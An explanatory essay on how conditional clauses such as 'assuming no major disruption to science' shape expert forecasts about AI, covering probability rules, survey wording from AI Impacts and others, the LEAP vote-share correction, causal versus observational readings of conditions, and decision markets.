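# How Conditional Clauses Change Expert Forecasts

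## What a conditional forecast says and why surveys ask for one

A conditional forecast is the probability that one thing will happen given that another thing holds, as in "If it stays dry, there is a 70% chance the match goes ahead." Researchers who survey experts about the future, especially the future of artificial intelligence (AI), often ask for such forecasts. They attach a clause to the question, such as "assuming no major disruption to science" or "if governments adopt no further regulation", and the expert answers for the world that the clause describes, which may not be the one we end up in. Readers often see the number later without its clause, in a headline or another researcher's summary, and take it for a plain prediction.

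### One question, three answers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, gave the often-quoted estimate of 2047 for when machines would outperform people at every task. The example here uses that year, but its probabilities are invented.

Let A stand for "machines can do every task by 2047" and C for "no major disruption to science before then". Someone who wants an expert's opinion can put the question in three ways:

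- What is the probability that machines can do every task by 2047? This is the unconditional forecast, written P(A).
- Assuming no major disruption to science, what is the probability that machines can do every task by 2047? This is the conditional forecast, written P(A|C).
- What is the probability that science escapes major disruption and machines can do every task by 2047? This is the joint probability, written P(A and C).

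An expert might imagine 100 equally likely ways the years to 2047 could go. In 80 of them science carries on undisturbed, and machines can do every task by 2047 in 40 of those. In the other 20 a war, a pandemic or a financial collapse interrupts research, and machines can do every task by 2047 in only 2. The same beliefs give her an unconditional forecast of 42% (42 of 100), a conditional forecast of 50% (40 of 80) and a joint probability of 40% (40 of 100).

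For P(A|C), she discards the 20 disrupted futures and finds A in 40 of the remaining 80. For P(A and C), she keeps all 100 and counts the 40 in which both things happen. Therefore P(A|C) = P(A and C) / P(C), here 0.40 / 0.80. The joint probability can never exceed the conditional or the unconditional one, but the conditional probability can be higher or lower than the unconditional one. Here it is higher because undisturbed science helps machines advance. If the clause had been "assuming a ten-year ban on training large models", it would presumably be lower.

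A conditional forecast also works like a bet with a refund. If she gives A a 50% chance assuming no disruption, she should consider 50 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if A happens without a disruption and refunds her money if a disruption occurs. So if war halts research in 2035, nobody can score her forecast, whatever machines can do in 2047.

### The law of total probability, and coherence

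One rule ties the conditional answers to the unconditional one, the law of total probability:

P(A) = P(A|C) × P(C) + P(A|not C) × P(not C)

The unconditional forecast is an average of the forecast if the condition holds and the forecast if it doesn't, each weighted by how likely that case is. For the imaginary expert, this is 0.50 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.42.

Because P(A) is an average of the two conditional forecasts, it always falls between them. A reader can therefore drop the clause without harm when the condition is nearly certain to hold or has no bearing on the event. In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, the statistician Anthony O'Hagan (2019) calls two quantities independent for a person if news about one would not change that person's beliefs about the other. His example is the date of the next British general election and the date of the next lunar eclipse visible from his home.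 The condition "no major disruption to science" is plainly not independent of the event in this sense.

The law works for any number of cases, provided they cover every possibility without overlap. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked people how likely each was. On average, economists gave the slow scenario 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. An economist's unconditional probability of a recession, for example, would be the sum of three terms, one for each scenario.

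Coherence means that a person's probabilities agree with one another under the rules of probability, including this law. The standard argument for coherence is that a bettor can make a certain profit from someone whose probabilities are incoherent. Suppose the expert, answering on different pages of a long survey, gives 40% to "A and C", 2% to "A and not C" and 50% to A. The first two should add up to the third, but they add up to 42%. A bettor trading at her stated probabilities sells her a $1 ticket on A for 50 cents, and buys from her a $1 ticket on "A and C" for 40 cents and another on "A and not C" for 2 cents. She has now paid 8 cents more than she received. If A happens, she collects a dollar and pays out a dollar, and if it does not, no ticket pays, so she loses the 8 cents either way.

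Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and they dispute how much it proves, since she could refuse to bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* entry notes that a bookmaker could also take the opposite side of every bet and give her a sure gain. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who originated the argument, took incoherence to be a kind of inconsistency. That reading matters for surveys because when three answers conflict, a reader cannot tell which of them the expert meant. An expert's answers can be coherent and still all be wrong.

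### Where the numbers come from

Researchers get these probabilities through expert elicitation. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, the engineer Granger Morgan defines it as seeking carefully reasoned judgments from experts about an uncertain quantity in their own field, often as probability distributions. He adds that these judgments, though subjective, must obey the laws of probability. Interviewers rarely begin by asking for a best guess, because people tend to stick close to the first number they name. In O'Hagan's preferred procedure, the interviewer first asks for the lowest and highest values the expert finds plausible, then for the median, the value the expert thinks the true answer is equally likely to be above or below.

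A panel median is the middle one of all the panelists' answers to a single question. Karger and colleagues take the median separately for each quantity, so "the median economist" behind a growth forecast need not be the same person as the one behind an employment forecast. O'Hagan asks of any pooled answer, "Whose probability distribution is this?", and when researchers combine answers by formula, it is nobody's. Morgan generally prefers showing the range of opinion to combining it.

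For conditional forecasts this has an awkward consequence. Three invented experts, each perfectly coherent, show it:

| | No disruption | Machines by 2047, given no disruption | Machines by 2047, given a disruption | Machines by 2047, unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 90% | 20% | 0% | 18% |
| Expert 2 | 50% | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Expert 3 | 80% | 90% | 10% | 74% |
| Panel median | 80% | 60% | 10% | 40% |

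Applying the law of total probability to the first three medians gives 50%, but the median unconditional forecast is 40%. Nobody on the panel made a mistake, because the law applies to each person's answers and not to the medians. Coherence should therefore be tested for each respondent, as Karger and colleagues did, writing back to participants whose answers clashed.

Many panels also include superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. Most of those in the Karger survey earned the label by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. They make a useful comparison group because, as Grace and colleagues concede, AI researchers may have no particular skill at forecasting. However, the superforecasters' record comes from geopolitical questions, and it is uncertain how much of that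 skill carries over to a question about 2050.

### Why survey designers add a condition

A condition can confine a question to what experts know. In July 2014 O'Hagan ran a workshop for a project that the UK Department of Health had commissioned on the demand for health services in 2035. The project needed the number of long-term conditions, such as diabetes and heart disease, among people aged 85 and over. Existing data supplied the rate of illness in 2012 and population projections supplied the number of old people in 2035, so the five experts judged only the percentage by which the rate would change. They judged it under "business as now", and a questionnaire a few days later covered other scenarios. The same reasoning applies to AI researchers, who may have a good sense of how fast their field moves but no special insight into the odds of a world war.

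Adding a conditional clause spares the expert one difficulty but introduces another. O'Hagan warns that judging one quantity assuming another takes a particular value is appreciably harder than judging a single quantity, and that hardly any research shows which questions of this kind experts answer reliably.

Conditions also keep unrelated catastrophes out of the answer. Morgan imagines asking a colleague how long the drive to the airport will take in normal traffic, with no major accidents, presidential motorcades, ice storms or terrorist attacks. The colleague ends up 98% sure of getting there in under an hour. This is the information Morgan wanted about the road, but it is a little optimistic as a guide to when to leave. If one day in 20 is abnormal, and the chance of arriving within the hour on such days is 40%, the overall chance is 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.05, or about 95%, so the risk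 of being late rises from 2% to 5%. Similarly, a technology forecast that sets aside wars and pandemics is informative about the technology but leaves out the risk that those events disrupt it. Excluding a war over AI from an AI forecast is also harder to justify than excluding an asteroid strike, because the war is related to AI.

A third use of conditional forecasts is to find out what people disagree about. Suppose two economists are forecasting the chance of an economic boom by 2050. One thinks highly capable AI is 80% likely and would bring a boom with probability 10%. The other thinks such AI is 10% likely and would bring a boom with probability 80%. If neither expects a boom without it, both give an unconditional forecast of 8%, and a survey that asked only for that forecast would miss their disagreement. Asking each for the probability of a boom given highly capable AI would reveal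 it. Karger and colleagues built their survey for this purpose. They collected unconditional forecasts, which they also call "all-things-considered", and then forecasts of the same quantities under each of their three scenarios. For annual growth in the late 2040s, the median economist gave 2.5% unconditionally and 3.5% under rapid progress, while the median AI expert on the panel gave 3.0% and 5.3%. The two groups were half a point apart on the unconditional question but nearly two points apart on growth under rapid AI progress.

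McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, used conditional forecasts to look for events that would change people's minds. They interviewed 24 people about the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100 and turned the answers into 75 questions about earlier events. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how high they would put the extinction risk if it happened and if it did not. McCaslin and colleagues used these estimates to score each question's value, so an event that would shift a forecast a lot but will almost certainly never happen scores low.

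The remaining reason to make a forecast conditional applies when its readers control the outcome. If official forecasters announced that Congress would surely close the deficit, members of Congress might feel less need to close it. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which supplies Congress with budget estimates, avoids this problem by assuming that current laws on taxes and spending generally remain in place. *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* states that these baseline projections "are not predictions" and that the agency does not try to guess how Congress will amend the law. In slides from January, CBO (2021) explains that it takes this approach because budget outcomes depend on what Congress does next.

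CBO's baseline assumes current law, which gives bills a fixed benchmark. Suppose a tax cut is due to expire and would cost $100 billion a year to extend. If CBO had put a 70% chance of extension into its baseline, $70 billion of the cost would already be there, and a bill to extend the cut would seem to cost only $30 billion. The drawback is that the baseline is harder to compare with an ordinary forecast. Karger and colleagues compare their economists' unconditional growth forecast with a set of others that includes CBO's. Since CBO's economic projections also assume current law, some of the gap between the economists' forecast and that set could come from this assumption rather than from AI.

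AI forecasters use a similar clause. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". If a government responds to the forecast by ordering such a slowdown, a later arrival would not prove the forecast wrong. The update lists this among its "all-things-considered" forecasts, so that label does not guarantee that a forecast is unconditional.

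### How readers go wrong

The easiest mistake is to drop the condition and report the imaginary expert's 50% as her forecast for the actual world, which was 42%. Even careful people do this. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) introduces the 2047 figure without its condition that science continues undisturbed, and so do Karger and colleagues, although their own survey keeps conditional and unconditional forecasts strictly apart. A reader can also misread the condition, for instance by taking "no further regulation" to mean no regulation at all. A reader who understands the condition may still wrongly assume that all the respondents applied it, when some may have skimmed past it and answered for the world they expect. Finally, a reader can combine incompatible answers, for instance by multiplying AI researchers' forecast given undisturbed science by superforecasters'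 probability that science stays undisturbed, which gives a number that neither group believes.

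## Finding the condition in an AI survey question

The surest place to find a condition is the question that respondents saw. AI Impacts, the research group behind the 2047 estimate, gives its wording in *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Respondents first read that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts told them to ignore aspects of tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as being accepted on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". In a separate sentence, it then told them to "assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" before asking about dates.

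The definition and the feasibility instruction specify the event being forecast. HLMI arrives when machines could do all the work, whether or not anyone uses them, so a law against robot surgeons would not delay it. The condition is the separate sentence about scientific activity, so anyone who copies only the question omits it.

### Where the "no disruption" clause came from

Some early polls had no conditional clause. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reproduces a question from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, where 123 people voted on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. "More than 50 years" and "never" each got 41% of the votes. The "never" votes could have come from people who thought the task impossible or from people who expected civilisation to collapse first.

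Sandberg and Bostrom's *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011) reports a poll they took at a conference held by Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute in January 2011. Their question began with a condition, "Assuming no global catastrophe halts progress", and asked for the years by which human-level machine intelligence had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. They defined this as a machine that could substitute for people in virtually all cognitive tasks. They collected 35 forms, and the median years were 2028, 2050 and 2150. They described the exercise as an informal poll of a self-selected group and advised readers to take it with a large grain of salt.

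Müller and Bostrom ran a larger survey in 2012 and 2013. They wrote to 549 people, and 170 replied. The recipients were people who had attended conferences on the theory of AI and on artificial general intelligence (AGI), members of the Greek AI association, and 100 of the most cited authors in the field. The survey asked them to assume that scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption", the same condition that AI Impacts later used. The median years were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

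The 2011 and 2012 wordings rule out different futures. A depression that halved research budgets in Europe and America would not be a global catastrophe that halts progress, so the 2011 respondents should have allowed for it, while the 2012 respondents could reasonably have ignored it. Excluding more bad futures should produce earlier dates, and the median year for a 50% chance did fall from 2050 to 2040. But Müller and Bostrom also asked about an easier target, a machine that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and surveyed different people, so nobody can say how much of the ten-year difference comes from the condition. It is also unclear whether a ban on training large AI models would count as a disruption under the later wording, since scientists in every other field would carry on.

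Müller and Bostrom's dates also depend on a condition that is not in the question, because the averages leave out respondents who ticked "never" instead of naming a year. For the 90% date, 28 of the 170 respondents ticked "never", so the median of 2075 describes only the other 142. Half of those 142 is 71 people, or 42% of all respondents. If "never" counted as the latest possible answer, the median would probably be later than 2075. The omission matters much less for the 50% date, because only seven people ticked "never".

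The paper's abstract and conclusion omit the condition. The conclusion is that AI systems will "very likely (with 90% probability)" reach overall human ability by 2075. Readers learn that this assumes science continues undisrupted only if they reach the printed question.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts and its collaborators ran their first survey in 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 352 machine-learning researchers, taken together, gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 45 years and a 10% chance within nine. The survey's definition of HLMI was based on Müller and Bostrom's but was more demanding, because it required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

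Neither the 2017 paper nor its supplement mentions the condition, so even a careful reader would have taken 2061 for an unconditional forecast. Respondents apparently did see the condition, though. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) gives the 2016 estimate, 2061, next to the 2022 estimate, 2059, and adds that "all of these estimates are conditional" on no major negative disruption.

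The 2022 questionnaire that AI Impacts (2022) posted puts the condition between the definition and the question, as the 2023 one does. The results page, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), states the condition in the same sentence as the forecast of 36.6 years. AI Impacts later revised the forecast date from 2059 to 2060 after small changes to its code and data cleaning.

In October 2023 AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could reach who had published the year before at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 people responded, 15% of those it contacted. To keep the survey short, it assigned questions at random, and 1,714 people answered the one about HLMI. Their combined forecast was a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

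*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The average curve reaches 50% in 2047, a year that no respondent need have named. The question format also made a large difference. AI Impacts gave half the respondents fixed probabilities and asked for years, and their curve reached 50% after 17 years, in 2040. It gave the other half fixed years and asked for probabilities, and their curve took 34 years, until 2057. Both halves saw the same condition and definition. The 17-year gap between these dates is larger than the 13 years by which the combined date moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so 2047 is a rough estimate even with its condition restored.

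AI Impacts also ran a round in 2024, which its *FAQ* on survey methods lists with "results coming soon". When AlexChalk (2025) asked a web forum for newer surveys in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Katja Grace, who leads the series, replied in July 2025 that the 2024 results should be out soon. AI Impacts does not appear to have published them by early December 2026, so the newest dates in the series are three years old.

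| Survey | Responses | Condition in the question | Year for a 50% chance | Condition in the authors' summary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, Sandberg and Bostrom | 35 | No global catastrophe halts progress | 2050 | No |
| 2012–13, Müller and Bostrom | 170 | No major negative disruption to science | 2040 | No |
| 2016, AI Impacts | 352 | No major negative disruption to science | 2061 | No |
| 2022, AI Impacts | 738 | No major negative disruption to science | 2060 | Yes |
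| 2023, AI Impacts | 2,778 | No major negative disruption to science | 2047 | Yes |

The dates are not directly comparable because those from 2011 and 2012–13 are medians of individual answers, the AI Impacts dates come from averaged curves, and the definition of the machine changed twice.

### Kinds of condition

Forecasts about AI come with several other conditions, and some are much likelier to hold than others.

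- A background condition sets aside large shocks from outside the field, as "no major negative disruption" does.
- A policy condition fixes what governments do. The Congressional Budget Office's assumption that current law stays in place is one, and "business as usual" usually works the same way.
- A scenario condition describes one path the technology might take. The economists who forecast growth given rapid AI progress were answering under a scenario condition.
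- A stage condition takes an earlier milestone as reached. "Assume that HLMI will exist at some point", AI Impacts told respondents in 2023, before asking how soon far more capable machines would follow.
- An exception is a condition that forecasters slip into a headline claim, such as the AI Futures Project's "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown".

Stage conditions are easy to overlook because a question's grammar can imply them without an "if". Sandberg and Bostrom asked how positive or negative the consequences of creating human-level machine intelligence were likely to be, which nobody can answer without supposing that someone creates it. Müller and Bostrom made the condition explicit by having respondents assume that HLMI "will at some point exist" before rating its effects.

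A respondent may also doubt that a stage condition will be met. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 60% chance that machines vastly better than humans at all professions would exist within 30 years of HLMI. Someone who thinks HLMI will probably never arrive can give that answer without contradicting themselves. The 60% applies only if HLMI arrives, and it doesn't indicate when or how likely that is.

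An exception differs from the other conditions mainly in where it appears. "No substantial deliberate slowdown" is a policy condition, which Lifland and colleagues put in brackets after their 2027 forecast for AI able to replace the best human researchers. The title of their post, which has the "intelligence explosion" happening in 2027 "after all", omits the condition. Their next sentence also omits it, giving a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The condition presumably applies to that forecast too, since the same slowdown would delay both. Lifland and colleagues also urge companies to pause or slow frontier development, the possibility their forecast excludes. Anyone who quotes "2027" to argue for a slowdown should add that the forecast assumes there won't be one.

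A forecast can also have more than one condition. The same post includes a simple model in which superintelligence is about a year away "conditional on a software-only singularity", meaning a runaway process in which AI systems improve their own software without needing many more chips. That is a scenario condition, and a reader using the figure would also have to apply the slowdown exception.

### Conditions and limits on the event

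Some qualifying phrases narrow the event being forecast without requiring respondents to assume anything, so they aren't conditions. AI Impacts used two such phrases in its 2023 survey. It asked some respondents for the probability that AI causes human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, "within the next 100 years". It asked others about extinction caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".

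A phrase in a survey question is a condition if the respondent should discard the futures in which it does not hold and forecast from the others. It is a limit if she should keep those futures and count them as ones in which the event did not happen. For example, the 100-year question has a time limit, so she keeps a future in which AI wipes out humanity in 2200 and counts it as a "no".

The difference can be large. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that people lose control of advanced AI, and that half of those cases would end in extinction. Her probability of extinction caused by loss of control is 5%, but her probability of extinction given loss of control is 50%. A hurried reader of the summary "extinction from loss of control: 5%" could mistake the first probability for the second, and so understate tenfold how likely she thinks extinction is if people lose control.

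Limits are also easier to work with than conditions. Narrowing an event can never make it more probable, so a forecast with a limit sets a minimum for the forecast without it. The *FAQ* argues on this basis that a 5% chance of extinction within 100 years presumably means at least a 5% chance for all time. Whether people's answers follow this rule needs to be tested. A forecast with a condition sets no such minimum, because removing the condition can raise or lower a coherent forecast.

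Certain words help somewhat in finding the condition. "Assuming", "given", "conditional on", "barring" and "absent" usually introduce conditions, while "by", "within" and "caused by" usually introduce limits. "If" is less dependable. In 2023 AI Impacts asked when each of 39 tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could build a system for it within a year "if they chose to". This "if" doesn't restrict which futures respondents consider, because they count a task as feasible even in a future where no lab chooses to build the system. The phrase is part of the definition of the event, as is "feasibility, not adoption".

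### How writers lose the condition

In both the preprint and the journal version of the 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the abstract correctly puts the condition "If science continues undisrupted" at the start of the sentence that gives the 2027 and 2047 dates.

Writers who repeat the number often leave those words out, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* does. That review also calls the figure a median, although it comes from an average of curves. A few lines later, the review warns that small changes in how a question is framed produce substantially different answers.

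News headlines are even shorter and can leave out the condition. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* omits both the condition and the 50% probability, and "could arrive" would be true of almost any year. VentureBeat's headline gave a 50% chance of AI beating humans at all tasks in 20 years without the condition, but the article included "if science continues undisrupted," so only readers who stopped at the headline missed it.

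The condition can get lost as a forecast is repeated, even if nobody is careless. AI Impacts prints the full question on its results page and, a few lines down, writes that the aggregate forecast "gives a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047". That is fair to someone who reads from the top, but people copy the later sentence, which could keep the condition with four more words.

Leaving out the condition probably makes HLMI look closer than respondents thought it was, because the condition mostly excludes futures in which research suffers. The size of the error is hard to judge because AI Impacts reports no estimate of how likely respondents thought a major disruption was, and without one nobody can calculate an unconditional date from 2047.

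The survey's other long-range question doesn't provide an unconditional version of the 2047 forecast. AI Impacts asked a separate group when all occupations would be fully automatable, with no mention of disruption, and the 50% date was 2116. But the definition and the preceding questions also differed, and AI Impacts lists the missing condition as only one of several possible reasons for the difference between the two dates.

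### The LEAP correction

A summary can also leave out the event that respondents were forecasting. This happened in 2025 with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute collects predictions from AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public.

In the first wave, in the summer of 2025, panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle roughly half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person about eight hours. In the rapid one, it writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes any human software engineer. The descriptions covered what AI could do, whether or not anyone adopted it. The Institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance.

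*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a November 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that the survey had actually asked panellists "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for the general level of progress. The 23% was therefore a predicted share of the panel's vote.

The Institute asked in this way because no instrument can measure which of three long descriptions came true. It planned to let the panel decide, and it can score and reward forecasts of the panel's vote. Forecasters call this intersubjective resolution. But a share of a vote is not a probability. In the post's example, an expert expects 30% of the panel to choose the slow scenario. She will write 30% whether she is 51% or 99% sure of that figure. Likewise, predicting that a candidate will win 55%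 of the vote does not mean giving the candidate a 55% chance of winning.

An expert who reports an average over all the futures she can imagine may still not be giving the probability of the scenario. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that progress is rapid, in which case half the panel will choose "rapid", and a 90% chance that it is slower, in which case a fifth will still choose "rapid". The share she expects is 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.23, so she would answer 23% while giving rapid progress a 10% chance. Her expected share is sure to equal her probability only if she expects the panel to be unanimous whatever happens.

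The post's original complaint was that even the slow scenario assumed a good deal of progress and that respondents could not choose "none of these". One of the report's authors answered that "best matching" covers futures outside the range, agreed that the results should include those words, and defended presenting them as probabilities. The Institute accepted the objection about vote shares later, after another forum writer, titotal, raised it with them. It changed both the report and its forum announcement, and by 2 December 2025 they read that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say that the state of AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario.

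This matters for conditional forecasts because the law of total probability weights each one by the probability of its scenario. Anyone who averaged the growth forecasts for each scenario using 23% and 28% as weights would have weighted them by votes instead of probabilities.

In the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, the Institute again let the panel settle the question, but this time it asked directly for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panellists will agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave 80%. Panellists also gave the year in which they expected this to happen, if it does, and the experts' median was 2050. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the heading over these results gives 2050 as the experts' median date for AGI without the condition, which is in the paragraph below, where the sentence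 with the date begins "Conditional on this occurring". An expert who held both median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.80 × 0.50, or 40%.

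## Working out what "absent regulation" asks experts to imagine

Suppose a survey asks, "Absent further regulation, what is the probability that AI causes a catastrophe by 2050?" The question gives no reason for the lack of further regulation, so it is hard to work out which world the condition describes.

An expert can treat the condition as something she has learned or as something imposed from outside. In the first, observational reading, she imagines hearing in 2050 that governments never added any rules, and asks what else is probably true of that world. In the second, interventional reading, she keeps her present view of how dangerous AI is and imagines that somebody has blocked every new rule. Statisticians often write the interventional forecast as P(A|do(C)) and the observational one as P(A|C).

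### Learning a condition and imposing it

The two readings lead to different answers whenever something that affects the risk also affects whether governments act. A technology's danger probably affects both, since governments tend to regulate frightening technology.

Take an expert, with invented numbers, who gives a 0.3 probability to a high-danger world and 0.7 to a low-danger one. She expects regulation with probability 0.8 if the danger is high and 0.2 if it is low. Without regulation, she puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.3 in the high-danger world and 0.02 in the low-danger one. Spread over 10,000 imagined futures, her beliefs look like this:

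| | High danger | Low danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All futures | 3,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 |
| Futures where no regulation arises | 600 | 5,600 | 6,200 |
| Catastrophes in those futures | 180 | 112 | 292 |
| Catastrophes if someone blocks regulation in every future | 900 | 140 | 1,040 |

On the observational reading, she looks only at the 6,200 futures where no regulation arises and finds 292 catastrophes, or 4.7%. On the interventional reading, she keeps all 10,000 futures, removes any regulation, and finds 1,040 catastrophes, or 10.4%. The observational figure is lower because the absence of regulation is evidence that danger is low. High-danger futures make up about 10% of the futures without regulation, compared with 30% of all futures.

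The two numbers are useful to different people. An insurer who sees that a country has passed no rules, and who cannot change that, needs the 4.7%. A legislator deciding whether to block a bill needs the 10.4%, because blocking it will not make AI any safer.

The observational reading can make a helpful policy look harmful. Suppose regulation would cut the expert's chance of catastrophe from 0.3 to 0.1 in the high-danger world and from 0.02 to 0.01 in the low-danger one. Imposing it everywhere would lower the risk from 10.4% to 3.7%. But of the 3,800 futures where regulation arises by itself, 2,400 are high-danger, and these account for 240 of the 254 catastrophes. Her observational forecast is therefore 6.7% with regulation and 4.7% without it. The law of total probability applies only to the observational figures, so averaging the interventional ones will not recover her unconditional forecast.

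Governments might also hold back from regulating because they are racing one another, and that rivalry would push companies to cut corners. In that case, an expert who learned that there was no regulation would estimate a higher risk than if she imagined removing regulation and leaving everything else unchanged.

Forecasters disagree about what would keep governments from acting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the ninth wave of the LEAP survey, in which the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030, and a 75% chance by 2034. A question that assumed no such restriction before 2035 would therefore describe a future that the median expert thinks is about 25% likely. Panellists who expected a late restriction argued that companies' voluntary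 restraint takes the place of state action. If they are right, companies are cautious in a world without restrictions, and learning that there were none should be somewhat reassuring.

Wording gives a weak hint about which reading a survey designer meant. "If governments adopt no further rules" sounds like a fact one might learn, while "if a court struck down every new rule" sounds like a change imposed from outside. "Absent", "without" and "assuming no" fit either reading.

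### The same problem in decision markets

Economists and bloggers have argued for years about this ambiguity in decision markets, where people bet on what will happen if an organisation makes a certain choice. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed using these markets to govern, a system he called futarchy. Open Philanthropy (2014) recorded some of his examples, including an aid agency that wants to know how much a water purification project would reduce deaths in a region, and a set of markets on the share prices of Fortune 500 companies, conditional on whether the chief executive leaves.

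In *Conditional Markets*, Hanson explains the mechanism with an example about troops and war. A dollar can be split into four tickets, one for each combination of moving the troops or not and having a war or not. Exactly one will pay a dollar. The ticket prices imply the probability of war if the troops move and if they stay, and a commander can compare the two.

*Futarchy's fundamental flaw* objects that these prices reveal probabilistic relationships, not causal ones. In its example, Tesla's board is deciding whether to fire Elon Musk, and traders bet on the share price in two markets, one that cancels all bets unless he is fired and one that cancels them unless he stays. But the board might fire him only after discovering something terrible about the company. Traders who foresee this will offer less in the "fired" market even if they think the company would do better without him. *Prediction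 Markets are Confounded* made the same objection earlier, using the 2016 US presidential election, and constructs a case where a society makes the wrong decision by following its markets. Hanson's own slides list "decision selection bias" among the potential problems.

One solution is to let chance make some of the decisions. The board could announce that a die roll will decide the matter in one case out of six, and that bets will count only in that case. The roll doesn't depend on the company's secrets, so a trader who learns that it led to a firing learns nothing else about the company, and the observational and interventional forecasts coincide. This works only if the board is willing to follow the result of the roll.

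Other defenders reply that the problem goes away if the board simply follows the prices, because then only what traders know can affect the decision. But traders can still learn from one another. Suppose a market is used to choose which of two coins to flip, and its traders want heads. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way up, and traders think there is a 40% chance that it always lands heads. They also see an 80% chance that someone will reveal the truth about coin B before the market closes. If the news is bad, A will be flipped and the bets on B refunded. Out of 100 such markets, 48 refund the bets on B. In the other 52, B is flipped and lands heads 40 times, so a ticket that pays $1 if B lands heads is worth 77 cents, while the same ticket on A is worth only 60. As a result, B is flipped in the 20 markets where no news arrives, even though A is more likely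 to land heads.

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that randomisation doesn't fix futarchy either, because it recovers causal estimates only by cutting the link between prices and decisions. The markets then either stop guiding decisions, keep the original flaw, or let wealthy traders buy the policies they want.

A survey designer has an easier task than a market designer because she can ask respondents to suppose that a die roll decided whether the condition holds, without anyone having to roll it. But she cannot score the answers. If the condition comes true in the ordinary way, the outcome tests the observational forecast, and only a real experiment would test the interventional one. Panellists who expect to be scored or paid for accuracy therefore have a reason to answer observationally, whatever readers of the results want to know.

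### "Business as usual" in a survey of 272 experts

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries about two policy conditions. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. The results appeared in June 2026.

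The survey covered 24 kinds of risk. Experts judged severity only for the risks they knew about, so the number of raters varied from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or harm on a similar scale, such as the global collapse of democracy.

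They did this twice. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, gives the wording, which began "Assuming Business as Usual, how likely is" each level of harm over the next five years. Business as usual meant that organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no further mitigations specific to AI. In the other scenario, "pragmatic mitigations", they "make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI". The mean probabilities of catastrophic harm by 2030 for five of the risks were:

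| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks reached a 10% chance of catastrophe, and with pragmatic mitigations only five did. Those counts slightly exaggerate the contrast. With mitigations, the five are all at 11% or 12%, and all 24 risks still have at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues also warn that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk across the 10% threshold.

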